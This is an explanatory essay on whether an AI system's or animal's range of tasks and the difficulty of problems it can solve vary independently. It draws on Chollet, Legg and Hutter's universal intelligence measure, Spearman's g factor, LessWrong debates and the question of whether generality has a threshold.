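# Whether generality and raw intelligence can vary independently

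## What generality and raw intelligence mean

Generality is how many kinds of task an animal, a person or a machine can handle, and raw intelligence is how hard a problem it can solve. The everyday phrase "general intelligence" combines the two, and researchers in psychology, animal behaviour and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over whether they are two properties or one.

Three cases show why the question arises. A mouse finds food, learns its way around a house, hides from cats and remembers which bait made it ill, but it never solves a problem that a person would call hard. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world's best chess player, in 1997, but it did nothing except play chess. Chollet (2019) observes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that neither the machine nor the lessons of building it carried over to anything except similar board games. Humans feed, navigate and hide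 roughly as mice do, and can also learn chess or algebra.

### Range and difficulty

Raw intelligence, which some researchers call "capability", is the difficulty of the problems a system can solve, whatever their range. Generality is how wide a range of tasks the system can handle, up to that level of difficulty.

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) built a metric that scores a single system on both generality and raw intelligence. They include the limit on difficulty because any agent with a finite brain or computer has to fail at some tasks. If generality meant success at everything, each failure on a hard problem would count against a system's breadth, and the two properties would be the same by definition. With the limit, a system is fully general if it solves every kind of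 task up to some level of difficulty, however low. A mouse is therefore not narrow because it fails at algebra, but it would be if it failed at tasks no harder than the ones it manages. The definition allows generality and raw intelligence to vary independently, but evidence is needed to show whether they do.

Researchers can put a number on a task's difficulty in two ways. They can use a property of the task, such as the size of a maze, the noise in a picture, or the number of smells a rat must remember. Or they can use other test-takers' results, and count a task as hard when most of them fail it. The two methods can give different results. Chollet points out that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest. A scale based on human failures would rate the longest-route puzzle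 as far harder, while one based on the steps a computer needs might not.

Whether the mouse counts as general can depend on how difficulty is measured. Its failure to read a street sign could show a gap in its range, or only that reading is too hard for it. If difficulty depends on how many mammals fail at a task, reading is among the hardest tasks, and failing at it doesn't make the mouse less general. But if difficulty depends on the computation involved, recognising a few letters may be no harder than the navigation the mouse does every night, in which case its failure to read is a gap in its range.

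The No Free Lunch theorem states that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so no system can be general across all of them. Chollet concludes that generality only makes sense relative to a chosen scope, and he chooses the tasks that fall within human experience. He disagrees with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists who wanted a single absolute scale for all agents. Legg and Hutter had condensed some seventy definitions of intelligence into one that combines breadth and success without separating them: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

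AI researchers make a similar distinction. "Levels of AGI", a framework that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, grades performance (depth) separately from generality (breadth), as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains. It measures depth by comparison with people, so a "virtuoso" system performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as the framework's example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI". According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also object that the framework classes breadth only as narrow or general, and they propose five levels instead. The objection is a good one here, because it is hard to ask whether breadth increases gradually with intelligence using a scale that has only two values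 for breadth.

A narrow system works on only a single task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), people usually have to reprogram such a system when the context changes even a little. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Generative AI vs. AGI* describes it as a machine that pursues many goals across many contexts, while the DeepMind framework bases its levels on percentiles of skilled adults.

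### What a system can do and what it can learn

A newborn child can do very little but can learn a great deal, while Deep Blue played chess very well but could learn very little. Any claim about breadth or intelligence must therefore specify whether it means present competence or the ability to learn new tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call these the actual and the potential view, and their experiments cover only the actual one.

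Chollet goes further and reserves the word "intelligence" for the potential side. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, across some scope of tasks and allowing for how unfamiliar those tasks are. Skill at a task is only the product of that process. He argues that because nobody is born knowing chess, a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and observers can fairly infer that the same person could have learned much else. The inference fails for a machine, because its developers can give it skill by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one on record. Given enough records, it could master any video game but would have almost no ability to handle anything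 new.

His scheme also distinguishes a training procedure from the program it produces. The program may play only one game, while the procedure can produce players for other games and so is less narrow. People often use one name for both.

A system can be competent at many tasks without much intelligence. An engineer could build one by bundling a thousand small programs, each for one easy job. But a system that could learn any of those jobs unaided might need the same machinery used to solve hard problems.

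### Three senses of "vary independently"

The claim that generality and raw intelligence vary independently can mean that every combination of the two is possible. It can also mean that the two do not correlate among existing systems, so knowing how broad a system is does not help predict how hard a problem it can solve. Or it can mean that someone could raise one without changing the other.

Generality and raw intelligence can be correlated even if every combination of the two is possible. Suppose each of the opening cases scores 1 or 0 on each property. The mouse gets 1 for generality and 0 for raw intelligence, Deep Blue gets 0 and 1, and the human gets 1 and 1. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every position gets 0 and 0, so every combination is possible on this coarse scoring. In a world of 100 systems, with 40 like the human, 40 like the noughts-and-crosses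 program, 10 like the mouse and 10 like Deep Blue, the correlation between the two properties would be 0.6. With 25 of each, it would be zero. With only the mouse, Deep Blue and the human, it would be −0.5, though the fourth combination would still be possible.

So somebody who points to a broad, simple animal has shown that a combination is possible and nothing about how common it is. Somebody who reports a strong correlation has not shown that the rare combinations cannot exist. (At the very bottom of the scale even the claim about possibility breaks down, because a system that solves nothing has no range either.)

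The claim that one property can be raised without the other is a claim about causes. On faster hardware, Deep Blue would have searched further ahead and played better chess, but it could not have done any new kinds of task. Chollet argues more generally that more built-in knowledge or training data can improve skill at a task without improving the ability to handle new ones. Separate evidence is needed on whether a system's range can be widened without also raising the difficulty of the tasks it can manage. The answer may differ between a chess program and a brain, where a better memory would probably help with many tasks at once.

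### The g factor

The best-known evidence that abilities correlate comes from human test scores. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared how finely people could discriminate sounds, lights and weights with estimates of their intelligence. People who did well on some tests tended to do well on the others. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for the pattern in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across a population. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019) describes it as one of the most replicated findings in psychological science.

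In this invented example with four tests, each number is the correlation between two of the tests, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Analogies | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Digit recall | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |
| Loading on g | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

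Factor analysis is a search for a small number of unobserved quantities that would reproduce such a table. In this one a single quantity is enough. Give each person a value, g, and suppose that the score on every test follows the rule

score = loading × g + remainder

where all scores are in standard deviations from the average and the remainder belongs to that test alone. The correlation between any two tests then equals the product of their loadings. For analogies and vocabulary that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for arithmetic and digit recall it is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the other four pairs work out in the same way. The average of the squared loadings is 0.575, so g accounts for 57.5 percent of the variation between people on these tests. This is Spearman's g factor, though real data never fit so neatly. Researchers have since run similar analyses on language models.

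The calculation uses only differences between people, so a strong g in a population does not establish how general any one member is. A thousand identical copies of someone who solves every easy task and no hard one would each be perfectly general, but their scores would not differ, so there would be no correlations and no g. Conversely, a population could have a strong g on the four tests above even if none of its members could find the way home. A test of finding the way home would give everyone a score of zero and correlate with nothing. Test designers remove items that everybody passes or everybody fails, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note, because such items do not distinguish between people, so a gap that everyone shares can disappear from the data.

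Individuals also depart from the pattern. By the table, someone two standard deviations above average on g should score 1.2 standard deviations above average on digit recall. But the part of the score that g doesn't predict has a standard deviation of 0.8. If that part follows a bell curve, about one such person in fifteen will score below average on digit recall.

Chollet compares g with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so a battery of athletic tests would yield a general factor too. That factor would not imply that a very fit person could cope with every physical environment, since human bodies are useless on the surface of Venus.

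It is also unclear what g is. The usual theory takes a pattern across people and reads it as a power inside each of them, which in van der Maas, Kan and colleagues' (2017) *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* is a famous example of a mistaken inference: one factor in the scores does not imply one general module in the brain. They set out two rival explanations. On the sampling theory, any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and the overlap alone makes the scores correlate. On the mutualism theory, abilities help one another grow, as language helps reasoning and reasoning helps language. Van der Maas and colleagues write the growth of an ability xᵢ as

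dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

The first term is the ability's own growth, at rate aᵢ, towards a ceiling Kᵢ. The second adds the growth contributed by every other ability xⱼ, with strength Mᵢⱼ. In the proof and simulation, the ceilings are uncorrelated, so no common cause makes some people better at everything, yet a positive manifold still appears. If all the interactions have the same strength, the model predicts exactly the same covariances as a single g with equal loadings.

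Scores from a single point in time can't distinguish those two models, but changes in scores over time might. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. The mutualism model also fitted the changes better than g theory did. The study covered only two abilities late in development, so it leaves early childhood open. If a single power lies behind g, breadth and intelligence in people may share one source. If g instead comes from abilities overlapping or helping each other grow, a mind built or raised differently might not show the same pattern.

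### Three positions

One position is that generality and raw intelligence are largely independent, so the mouse and the chess program are ordinary cases. Opponents hold that the two go together, because whatever solves hard problems also works across different kinds of problems. Others reject this framing and deny that either is a single quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, for example, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) oppose every "linear model" that ranks minds along one line. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) partly agree in *On the Measure of a Model*. They find no stable definition of intelligence and propose that researchers evaluate generality instead.

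## The case that the two are largely independent

In July 2022 cubefox, a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, a forum with many writers on AI safety, argued that intelligence and generality are independent. The title of the post, *Are Intelligence and Generality Orthogonal?*, alludes to the orthogonality thesis, an older claim that a mind's level of intelligence and its ultimate goals are orthogonal, meaning that neither limits the other. Cubefox knew of nobody who had spelled out the same idea for intelligence and generality before.

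### Smarter without being broader

The argument rests on comparisons in which one system solves harder problems than another but not more kinds of problem. AlphaGo played better Go than its predecessor at DeepMind, and neither program could do anything else. In a later comment, cubefox applied the same reasoning to people. Someone with a PhD is more intelligent than a child but not more general, since the child already talks, climbs, recognises faces and guesses what other people want. A bolder claim about species is that humans are far more intelligent than chimpanzees but hardly more general, and that insects are fairly general with very little intelligence.

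The two Go programs are the safest example, because their developers fixed the range of tasks each could do. The comparison between the child and the PhD holder is harder to judge, because quantum mechanics could be a new kind of task or a harder version of predicting how things move, which every child does when catching a ball. Counting each university subject as a separate task would make the PhD holder look much broader. But if generality only covers tasks up to a system's own limit of difficulty, failing at quantum mechanics doesn't make the child less general, and cubefox's verdict still holds.

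### Why the physical world counts as the widest domain

According to cubefox, AlphaGo is narrow because its domain, the part of the world its plans can involve, is small. *General intelligence*, an article from the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example that AlphaGo could not have phoned its opponent, Lee Sedol, in the middle of the night to make him play worse the next day. AlphaGo planned only over legal moves, but the outcome of a real game also depends on the players' sleep and pride, the prize money and the computers involved. A system that could use all of these would need to understand people and telephones as well as Go.

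cubefox argues that most animals already have the whole physical world as their domain, and finds it hard to see what could be more general. Whether a mouse eats tonight, for example, depends on the weather, the cat, a closed door and its own tiredness, and the mouse has to deal with whichever of these matters.

The later comment explains how animals manage this, using the idea of predictive coding. An animal continually predicts what its senses will register next, moves accordingly, and learns from its mistakes. It has to do so in real time, because a falling branch doesn't wait. A language model works through a much more abstract interface, taking in and producing pieces of text, and nothing in the text changes while the model computes. By this standard a mouse is more general than a chatbot that can discuss any subject. (It is also why cubefox expects that an artificial mouse would be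 easy to scale up to human intelligence.)

But acting in real time is a different property from handling many kinds of task. A robot vacuum cleaner acts in the physical world in real time, and it is narrow. A paralysed person who spells out words with eye movements is slow and can hardly act on anything, yet can think about as many subjects as anyone else. Cubefox could answer that the vacuum cleaner learns almost nothing and that the paralysed person's brain is still predicting what it will sense. Even so, the physical world seems to matter mainly because it presents so many kinds of problem. An animal's survival in it is good evidence of breadth, but isn't the same thing as breadth. The contrast with language models is also less sharp than Cubefox suggests, since engineers can train the same kind of network on camera images and robot movements.

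### The four combinations

If the two properties are independent, there should be examples of every combination.

| | Few kinds of task | Many kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard problems** | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Adult human |
| **Only easy problems** | Noughts-and-crosses program, thermostat | Mouse, insect, simple household assistant |

Some familiar examples of narrow brilliance fit the table badly. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads, but the computation takes very few steps. The calculator belongs in the top row if difficulty means how often people fail, and in the bottom row if it means how much computation the task takes. Bats interpret sonar better than any person, but they also feed, navigate and raise young, so the bat isn't narrow even though this skill is.

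Savants, people with an extraordinary gift for music or calendar dates and severe difficulties elsewhere, raise the same problem. One commenter on the post cited the hero of the film *Rain Man* as a case of high intelligence without generality. But a savant who can walk through a crowded room and recognise a relative operates in the real-world domain that cubefox takes as the mark of generality, and looks narrow only in comparison with other people.

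AI systems are more convincing examples of high intelligence with low generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take up the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of AI systems as "savants", with superhuman abilities in some areas and subhuman ones in others. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another LessWrong post, describes a possible AI with the bare minimum of generality and overwhelming strength in one field. Such a system would be a little more general than Deep Blue but could have much more impact.

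The opposite case, generality without much raw intelligence, requires a system that does many simple things. A household assistant might set timers, read out the weather, reorder soap and do five hundred other easy jobs, but it could not do an equally easy job that its makers left out. If they left out most easy jobs, the assistant is narrow despite its long list of abilities.

Insects may do better, because they have to cope with whatever they encounter. But male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, which a commenter on the post took as a sign that their internal model of the world is very simple. The beetles can find mates well enough where there are no bottles. Their range may be wide within their usual surroundings and much narrower outside them, so insects are better evidence of broad present competence than of a broad ability to learn.

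### When "intelligence" means both

Matthew Barnett, another LessWrong writer, suggested to cubefox that people usually use "intelligence" for the two properties multiplied together:

everyday intelligence = generality × raw intelligence

This would explain why a chess program doesn't strike most people as intelligent, however well it plays. It also means that intelligence in Barnett's sense can correlate with generality even when raw intelligence doesn't. In the earlier invented world with 25 systems of each kind, generality and raw intelligence were uncorrelated. Their product is 1 for the 25 humans and 0 for the other 75 systems, and its correlation with generality is about 0.58. Cubefox accepts that independence fails for the product and claims it only for the ingredients.

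### Range without any intelligence

One commenter objected that independence leads to an absurdity. The objection uses a graph with the number of tasks a system can do on the horizontal axis and how well it does them on the vertical axis. If every combination were possible, there would have to be a system that could do many tasks, but with zero competence. But a system with zero competence can't do any tasks, so it belongs at the origin.

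Cubefox claimed only that the two are "largely orthogonal", conceding that perfect orthogonality isn't plausible, particularly if zero is allowed. Cubefox noted that the original orthogonality thesis has exceptions too. For example, animals aren't intelligent enough to grasp the goal of spreading their genes, so they pursue things like sex instead. Cubefox gave insects as an example of high generality with low intelligence, and the objector came to agree with it.

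The concession does little to weaken the case for independence if the impossible combinations all lie at zero. It would weaken the case more if each new kind of task required a little extra intelligence, because the minimum intelligence would then rise with range, leaving a whole region of the graph empty. If insects are as broad as cubefox thinks, that minimum must rise slowly, at least up to an insect's range.

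Another commenter suggested asking how strongly the two correlate rather than whether they are orthogonal. Some people are polymaths and others are specialists who are brilliant at one thing, but there are also signs that cleverer people tend to do better in several areas. Cubefox's examples can't show how strong the correlation is, and the post contains no survey of many systems that might show it to be weak.

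Some evidence from language models suggests that generality and raw intelligence are largely independent. Dhar and colleagues argue that scores on intelligence puzzles, including some based on Raven's matrices (a pattern-completion test for people), don't predict how well models answer questions, summarise documents or write code. If the puzzles measure raw intelligence, then it is a poor guide to the range of useful tasks a model can do well. But the puzzles may be bad measures of raw intelligence.

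### The chicken and the Rubik's cube

The commenter who drew the graph also asked whether a chicken has general intelligence. The commenter wrote that a chicken can perform a wide range of tasks, but poorly, and that it does worse than chance at most of them. For example, it would do worse with a scrambled Rubik's cube than a robot arm that turns the faces at random, which must eventually solve the cube.

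The robot would eventually solve the cube, but the cube has about 43 quintillion positions, so at one turn a second this would take more than a trillion years on average. In practice, both the robot and the chicken score zero. The robot's advantage also comes from its hardware, since its designers built it to grip and turn cubes and the chicken has only a beak. If generality covers only tasks within a system's limit of difficulty, the cube is irrelevant to how general the chicken is.

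A better version of the objection would use easy tasks. A chicken would probably fail most tasks drawn at random from those that need only a few steps of computation, because many would involve symbols that mean nothing to it. In reply to another commenter, cubefox suggested instead using the tasks animals usually face, such as finding food and a safe place to sleep, surviving and reproducing. Chickens do well on those tasks, but evolution shaped them for exactly that, so they look general largely because of which tasks were chosen.

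Human generality may depend on a similar choice. According to *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)*, people who judge whether an AI is "general" are often judging whether it fits existing jobs, which societies sized to suit humans because only humans were available to do them. An AI that fails in such a job doesn't necessarily lack some core of generality. If AI agents come to outnumber people and employers reshape jobs around them, humans could be the ones who seem to have odd gaps in their abilities.

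### Whether humans are broader than chimpanzees

Cubefox wrote the post partly in response to the Arbital article, which treats humans as much more general than chimpanzees. The article points out that bees build hives by instinct and beavers build dams, while a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point about human ancestors, who seldom faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, yet whose descendants turned out to be versatile problem-solvers. Both sources accept that human generality has limits.

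Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides are measuring different things. The Arbital article is about how many fields a species can learn, including ones for which it has no instincts. Cubefox's real-world domain covers where an animal can already perceive and act. A chimpanzee could perceive and act in as much of the world as a human but be able to learn far fewer fields.

The rest depends on how researchers measure difficulty, as it did for the mouse that can't read a street sign. The Arbital article claims that calculus is objectively much easier than walking, and that people find walking easier only because evolution prepared them for it. If that is right, a chimpanzee that walks and climbs but can't learn calculus has a large gap in its range. So the claim that humans are "hardly more general" needs a scale on which abstract subjects are hard, and cubefox doesn't supply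 one.

The article does agree with cubefox that a mind could be highly general yet weaker than a human's, perhaps because it lacks the special abilities humans evolved for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another. Its writer knows of no such mind, but sees no reason to assume that broad learning and human-level performance must go together in minds of very different design.

### Breadth that needs a minimum of intelligence

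Another question in the thread was whether anything could be far more general than humans. If people have large blind spots, an otherwise weaker AI might be able to exploit them. Cubefox thought this unlikely because blind spots put a species at a disadvantage against its competitors, so evolution would already have removed any that were easy to fix.

But cubefox also gave two reasons for doubt. First, brains do many things at once but are slow at long chains of steps, so some forms of generality might be easier to reach with computer chips than with neurons. Second, greater generality might work only above a certain level of intelligence. A lineage could then grow steadily more intelligent for a long time without becoming more general, and suddenly become much more general when it reached that level. Cubefox suggested human culture as an example, but admitted that this would contradict the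 claim that humans are hardly more general than other animals.

A threshold would also limit what the original comparisons can prove. AlphaGo and its predecessor, or a mouse and a chimpanzee, could differ greatly in intelligence but hardly at all in range because both are on the same side of the threshold. Cubefox guessed that scaling AI, meaning building larger networks and training them on more data, would be enough to raise raw intelligence but not generality. Developers could keep finding this until a model reached the threshold.

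## The case that breadth and intelligence come together

Other writers think a system that can solve very hard problems can usually solve many kinds of problems too. Some include breadth in their definition of intelligence. Others argue that people use the same mental machinery for all sorts of problems, so improving it helps with all of them. The strongest claim is that generality has a threshold, as cubefox suspected, and that no system below it can solve the hardest problems.

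### Breadth as part of the definition

The definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments also has a mathematical version. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give each agent a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. Each environment μ, such as a game, responds to those actions and gives rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and Legg and Hutter only include environments where the total can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. E contains all such environments that a computer could simulate, however long their descriptions.

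There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Under this weighting, agents that expect the simple pattern score higher on average.

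Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Reward in A (weight 1/2) | Reward in B (weight 1/4) | Reward in C (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All-rounder | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 0.5 |
| Master of B and C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |

The all-rounder's score is 4/7 × 7/8 = 0.5, the same as the specialist's. Breadth raises the score, since the specialist would get 0.75 if it also mastered B. But the third agent masters more environments than the specialist and scores less. Someone who knows only that an agent scored 0.5 can't tell whether it does one thing perfectly or three things fairly well. Like Barnett's product of generality and raw intelligence, the formula combines two properties in one number, so it can't show whether they rise together.

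The specialist does well here only because its single environment carries more than half of the total weight. Chess takes many more bits to describe. If it took 100 bits, perfect play would add less than 10⁻³⁰ to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score very low, below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, picks the one with the best record 90 percent of the time, and otherwise picks at random. This learner would score higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments, even though it would never play good chess.

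The weights also don't measure how hard a problem is. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that is as easy as possible because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They would call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. A high score therefore requires breadth across simple environments, but is a much weaker measure of the hardest problem an agent can solve.

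Legg and Hutter's examples of simple learners are better evidence of a real connection. The learner with the table fails at a game that rewards the player only for alternating between "up" and "down", because it can't relate its next action to its last one. A second learner, which remembers the last two steps, can play this game. But it does badly at a playground slide game, where resting at the bottom gives a small immediate reward, while climbing gives nothing until the player slides down and receives sixteen times as much. A third learner adds up the next two rewards before choosing, so it climbs. In general, each learner can exploit whatever the previous one could, and more.

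More memory or foresight lets learners in this family both solve harder problems and handle a wider range of environments. By contrast, more foresight would only have made Deep Blue better at chess. Improving part of a system seems to increase both its intelligence and its generality when the system uses that part for everything.

The measure has practical problems too. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a test from the formula is not straightforward, because no program can calculate K exactly. The length of a description also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for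 the weights. If the three environments in the table counted equally, the specialist would fall from joint first to last, scoring 0.33 against 0.57 for the all-rounder and 0.67 for the master of B and C.

Even the human score is uncertain. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

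### One capacity behind many skills

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever allows humans to learn fields that evolution never prepared them for. In the Arbital article, he argues that humans could hardly be better than other primates at so many things unless those things had something in common. For example, activities as different as sailing a ship, forging iron and fighting with a spear all require people to break long plans into familiar chunks and correct their movements as they go. If human brains are better at both, people will be better at all three activities without a separate instinct for each. Yudkowsky admits that the example is far too simple, since human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in many other ways.

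This capacity is different from the g factor, which describes differences between people. Yudkowsky illustrates the distinction with an inventor who wants to build the first aeroplane. The inventor needs to know how birds stay in the air at all, and learns little from studying why some pigeons fly faster than others.

The argument is stronger when two tasks have more in common. A system that can drive blue cars can very nearly drive red ones. But a program can play noughts and crosses without anything like human intelligence, and Go turned out not to require it either, although some people had predicted that it would. The disputed cases lie in between, such as whether an AI could be a superhuman engineer and understand very little about people.

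Yudkowsky expects that most people underestimate how much the mental work behind different tasks overlaps. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain would have seen the difference between a ship and an anvil, but not the motor control that shipbuilding and smithing both require. Neuroscientists have since identified some of this shared work, and he expects future discoveries to reveal more. The history of Go is a reason for caution, because researchers found that playing it shared less with the rest of human thought than some had assumed.

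On If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use AI to show that some methods are more general than others. Deep Blue couldn't play even a simpler board game such as draughts, and its method, the first to master chess, didn't master Go. The method behind AlphaGo, the first to master Go, also broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games, with some changes. This supports a link between depth and breadth, because Go, the harder game, needed a more general method than chess did.

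It is only one comparison, though, and it concerns the training method, which, as Chollet notes, can be less narrow than the programs it produces. (Later versions of AlphaGo complicate this.)

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend judging generality by how much a system can learn, rather than by how much it knows. They imagine two people new to a town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies a map. Beth has to spend more time planning each journey, but she can find her way to new places, avoid rush-hour traffic or even design the streets of another town. Beth's deeper understanding gives her more breadth, but Alice's narrow method could still be faster for a short list of fixed tasks, such as travelling the routes she has memorised.

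They concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Shared machinery could explain why abilities rise together in similar brains but, as Yudkowsky's own warning in the Arbital article implies, it doesn't show that abilities must rise together in every possible mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a shared capacity. They define general intelligence as just the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, which is almost exactly Legg and Hutter's wording.

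### Whether generality has a threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares think that generality comes in degrees. The 2023 LessWrong post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues instead that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Its writer agrees with much of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about the dangers of AI, and thinks the disagreement with Yudkowsky over degrees of generality is mostly about wording.

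The main argument is an analogy with computers. A machine is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A machine that falls just short of Turing-completeness can't carry out some computations, however fast it runs. The writer thinks human thought has passed a similar threshold, because people can form a concept of anything that mathematics can describe. They also combine details into larger concepts, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a crowd of traders becomes a market. Some systems are too complicated to hold in mind, but pen and paper help, and the writer sees this as a limit only on how much people can think about at once.

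Any mind inside the world is also smaller than the world, so it has to work with summaries. Atoms, cells and governments follow very different rules, and a mind can't know in advance which kind it will meet next. The writer concludes that a mind must be able to model anything to cope in general.

In the discussion below the post, the writer added that a general mind must be able both to build any model and to plan with one it has only just built. For example, someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses might read the rules and have an hour to prepare for a match against a machine that moves at random. They would probably notice that the centre square is valuable before playing a practice game. By contrast, the writer claims that an animal that finds a new fruit learns what it is and whether to eat it only by trying it.

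cfoster0, a commenter who thinks there is no such threshold left for AI to cross, objected that Turing-completeness is very easy to achieve. Some extremely simple systems have it, and general-purpose computers have had it for decades. If minds have a comparable threshold, many animals and older AI systems may already be past it, and most of the progress since has come from somewhere else. cfoster0 thinks it came from accumulating better concepts and rules of thumb, which humans could do faster once they had language and could pass on what they learned.

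AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, gives this objection some support. It plans with every possible model of its environment, so it is as general as an agent can be. No computer can run it, and cfoster0 knew of no workable approximation whose performance gains matched its generality. The writer replied that general planning is only worthwhile once a mind has a rich model of the world, and that simple systems do better with specialised methods.

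cfoster0 also pointed out that people once thought logic, planning, strategy games, language and art would each require some core of general intelligence. AI developers then managed them one at a time. For the writer, the best evidence of a threshold is that humans seem able to understand whatever they study. Without true generality, octopuses might carry out successful plans that no human could make sense of. cfoster0 answered that animals and the universe were baffling at first, and became less so as people pooled their observations over many generations.

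This last exchange doesn't settle much, because people may not notice what they can't understand. Another commenter noted that the flexible, conscious part of the mind can reliably follow only tens of steps, which also makes human thought look less like a universal computer.

Others in the discussion tried to combine a threshold with gradual change. One agreed that universality is all-or-nothing but expected the abilities behind it to grow steadily, so that a system could cross the threshold without any sudden jump in what it can do. Another suggested the sum of a geometric series:

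a + ar + ar² + ar³ + … = a/(1 − r), for r between 0 and 1

The sum of the series a + ar + ar² + ... is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8, and 10a when r is 0.9. At r = 1 the sum is infinite. If each idea led on average to r further ideas, a steady increase in r would at first bring modest gains, then large ones, and finally a chain of ideas that never died out. An observer could see both a gradual improvement and a real threshold. The series can't show whether minds work like this.

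A sceptical commenter found that treating general intelligence as all-or-nothing meant either doubting that humans have it or believing that most animals and language models do. The writer avoids this by allowing a general mind to be weak, for example because it has little computing power or because its instincts usually take over. But a weak general mind would behave much like a very good collection of specialised abilities, so an observer could not tell from behaviour which of the two it was.

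The writer thought the language models of 2023 were such collections. A model told that a made-up word stands for −1 could add 3 to it and get 2. According to the writer, it did this by putting the new word into a slot it already had for variables, and the same trick at higher levels of abstraction explained the rest of its abilities. One commenter instead predicted that good tests would reveal modest "fluid intelligence", the ability to work out new methods, and that it would increase gradually in later models.

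One participant proposed removing every mention of a scientific field from an AI's training data, giving it the problems that led people to create the field, and seeing whether it reinvented the field. The writer agreed that this test would be useful, but had already pointed out a problem with a similar one, in which an AI learns only from material up to a certain date and then tries to make later discoveries. A small advance might require only combining known ideas, while a large one would be beyond most humans. This is a fair point about what a single result would prove, but it makes the threshold very hard to detect. Some researchers think AI has already passed it. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current systems are generally intelligent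 by reasonable standards.

Even if the threshold exists, it links generality to raw intelligence only at the point where a mind crosses it. The writer holds that all minds above it are equally general but differ in working memory, computing power and how well they use their general reasoning. Their raw intelligence could therefore vary enormously while their generality stayed the same, which is close to what cubefox believes about the child and the PhD holder.

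### Whether hard problems require breadth

For the link to hold above the threshold too, harder problems would have to require more kinds of knowledge. The usual argument is that hard problems draw on many fields, so a system that keeps improving in one field will have to learn the others.

Chess is the clearest case against this. The rules fix everything that can happen on the board, so a program can get better by examining more positions without learning about anything else, which is how Deep Blue reached the top of the game. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Kasparov and Deep Blue played at the same level, but Kasparov had much more breadth, so playing chess that well doesn't require it.

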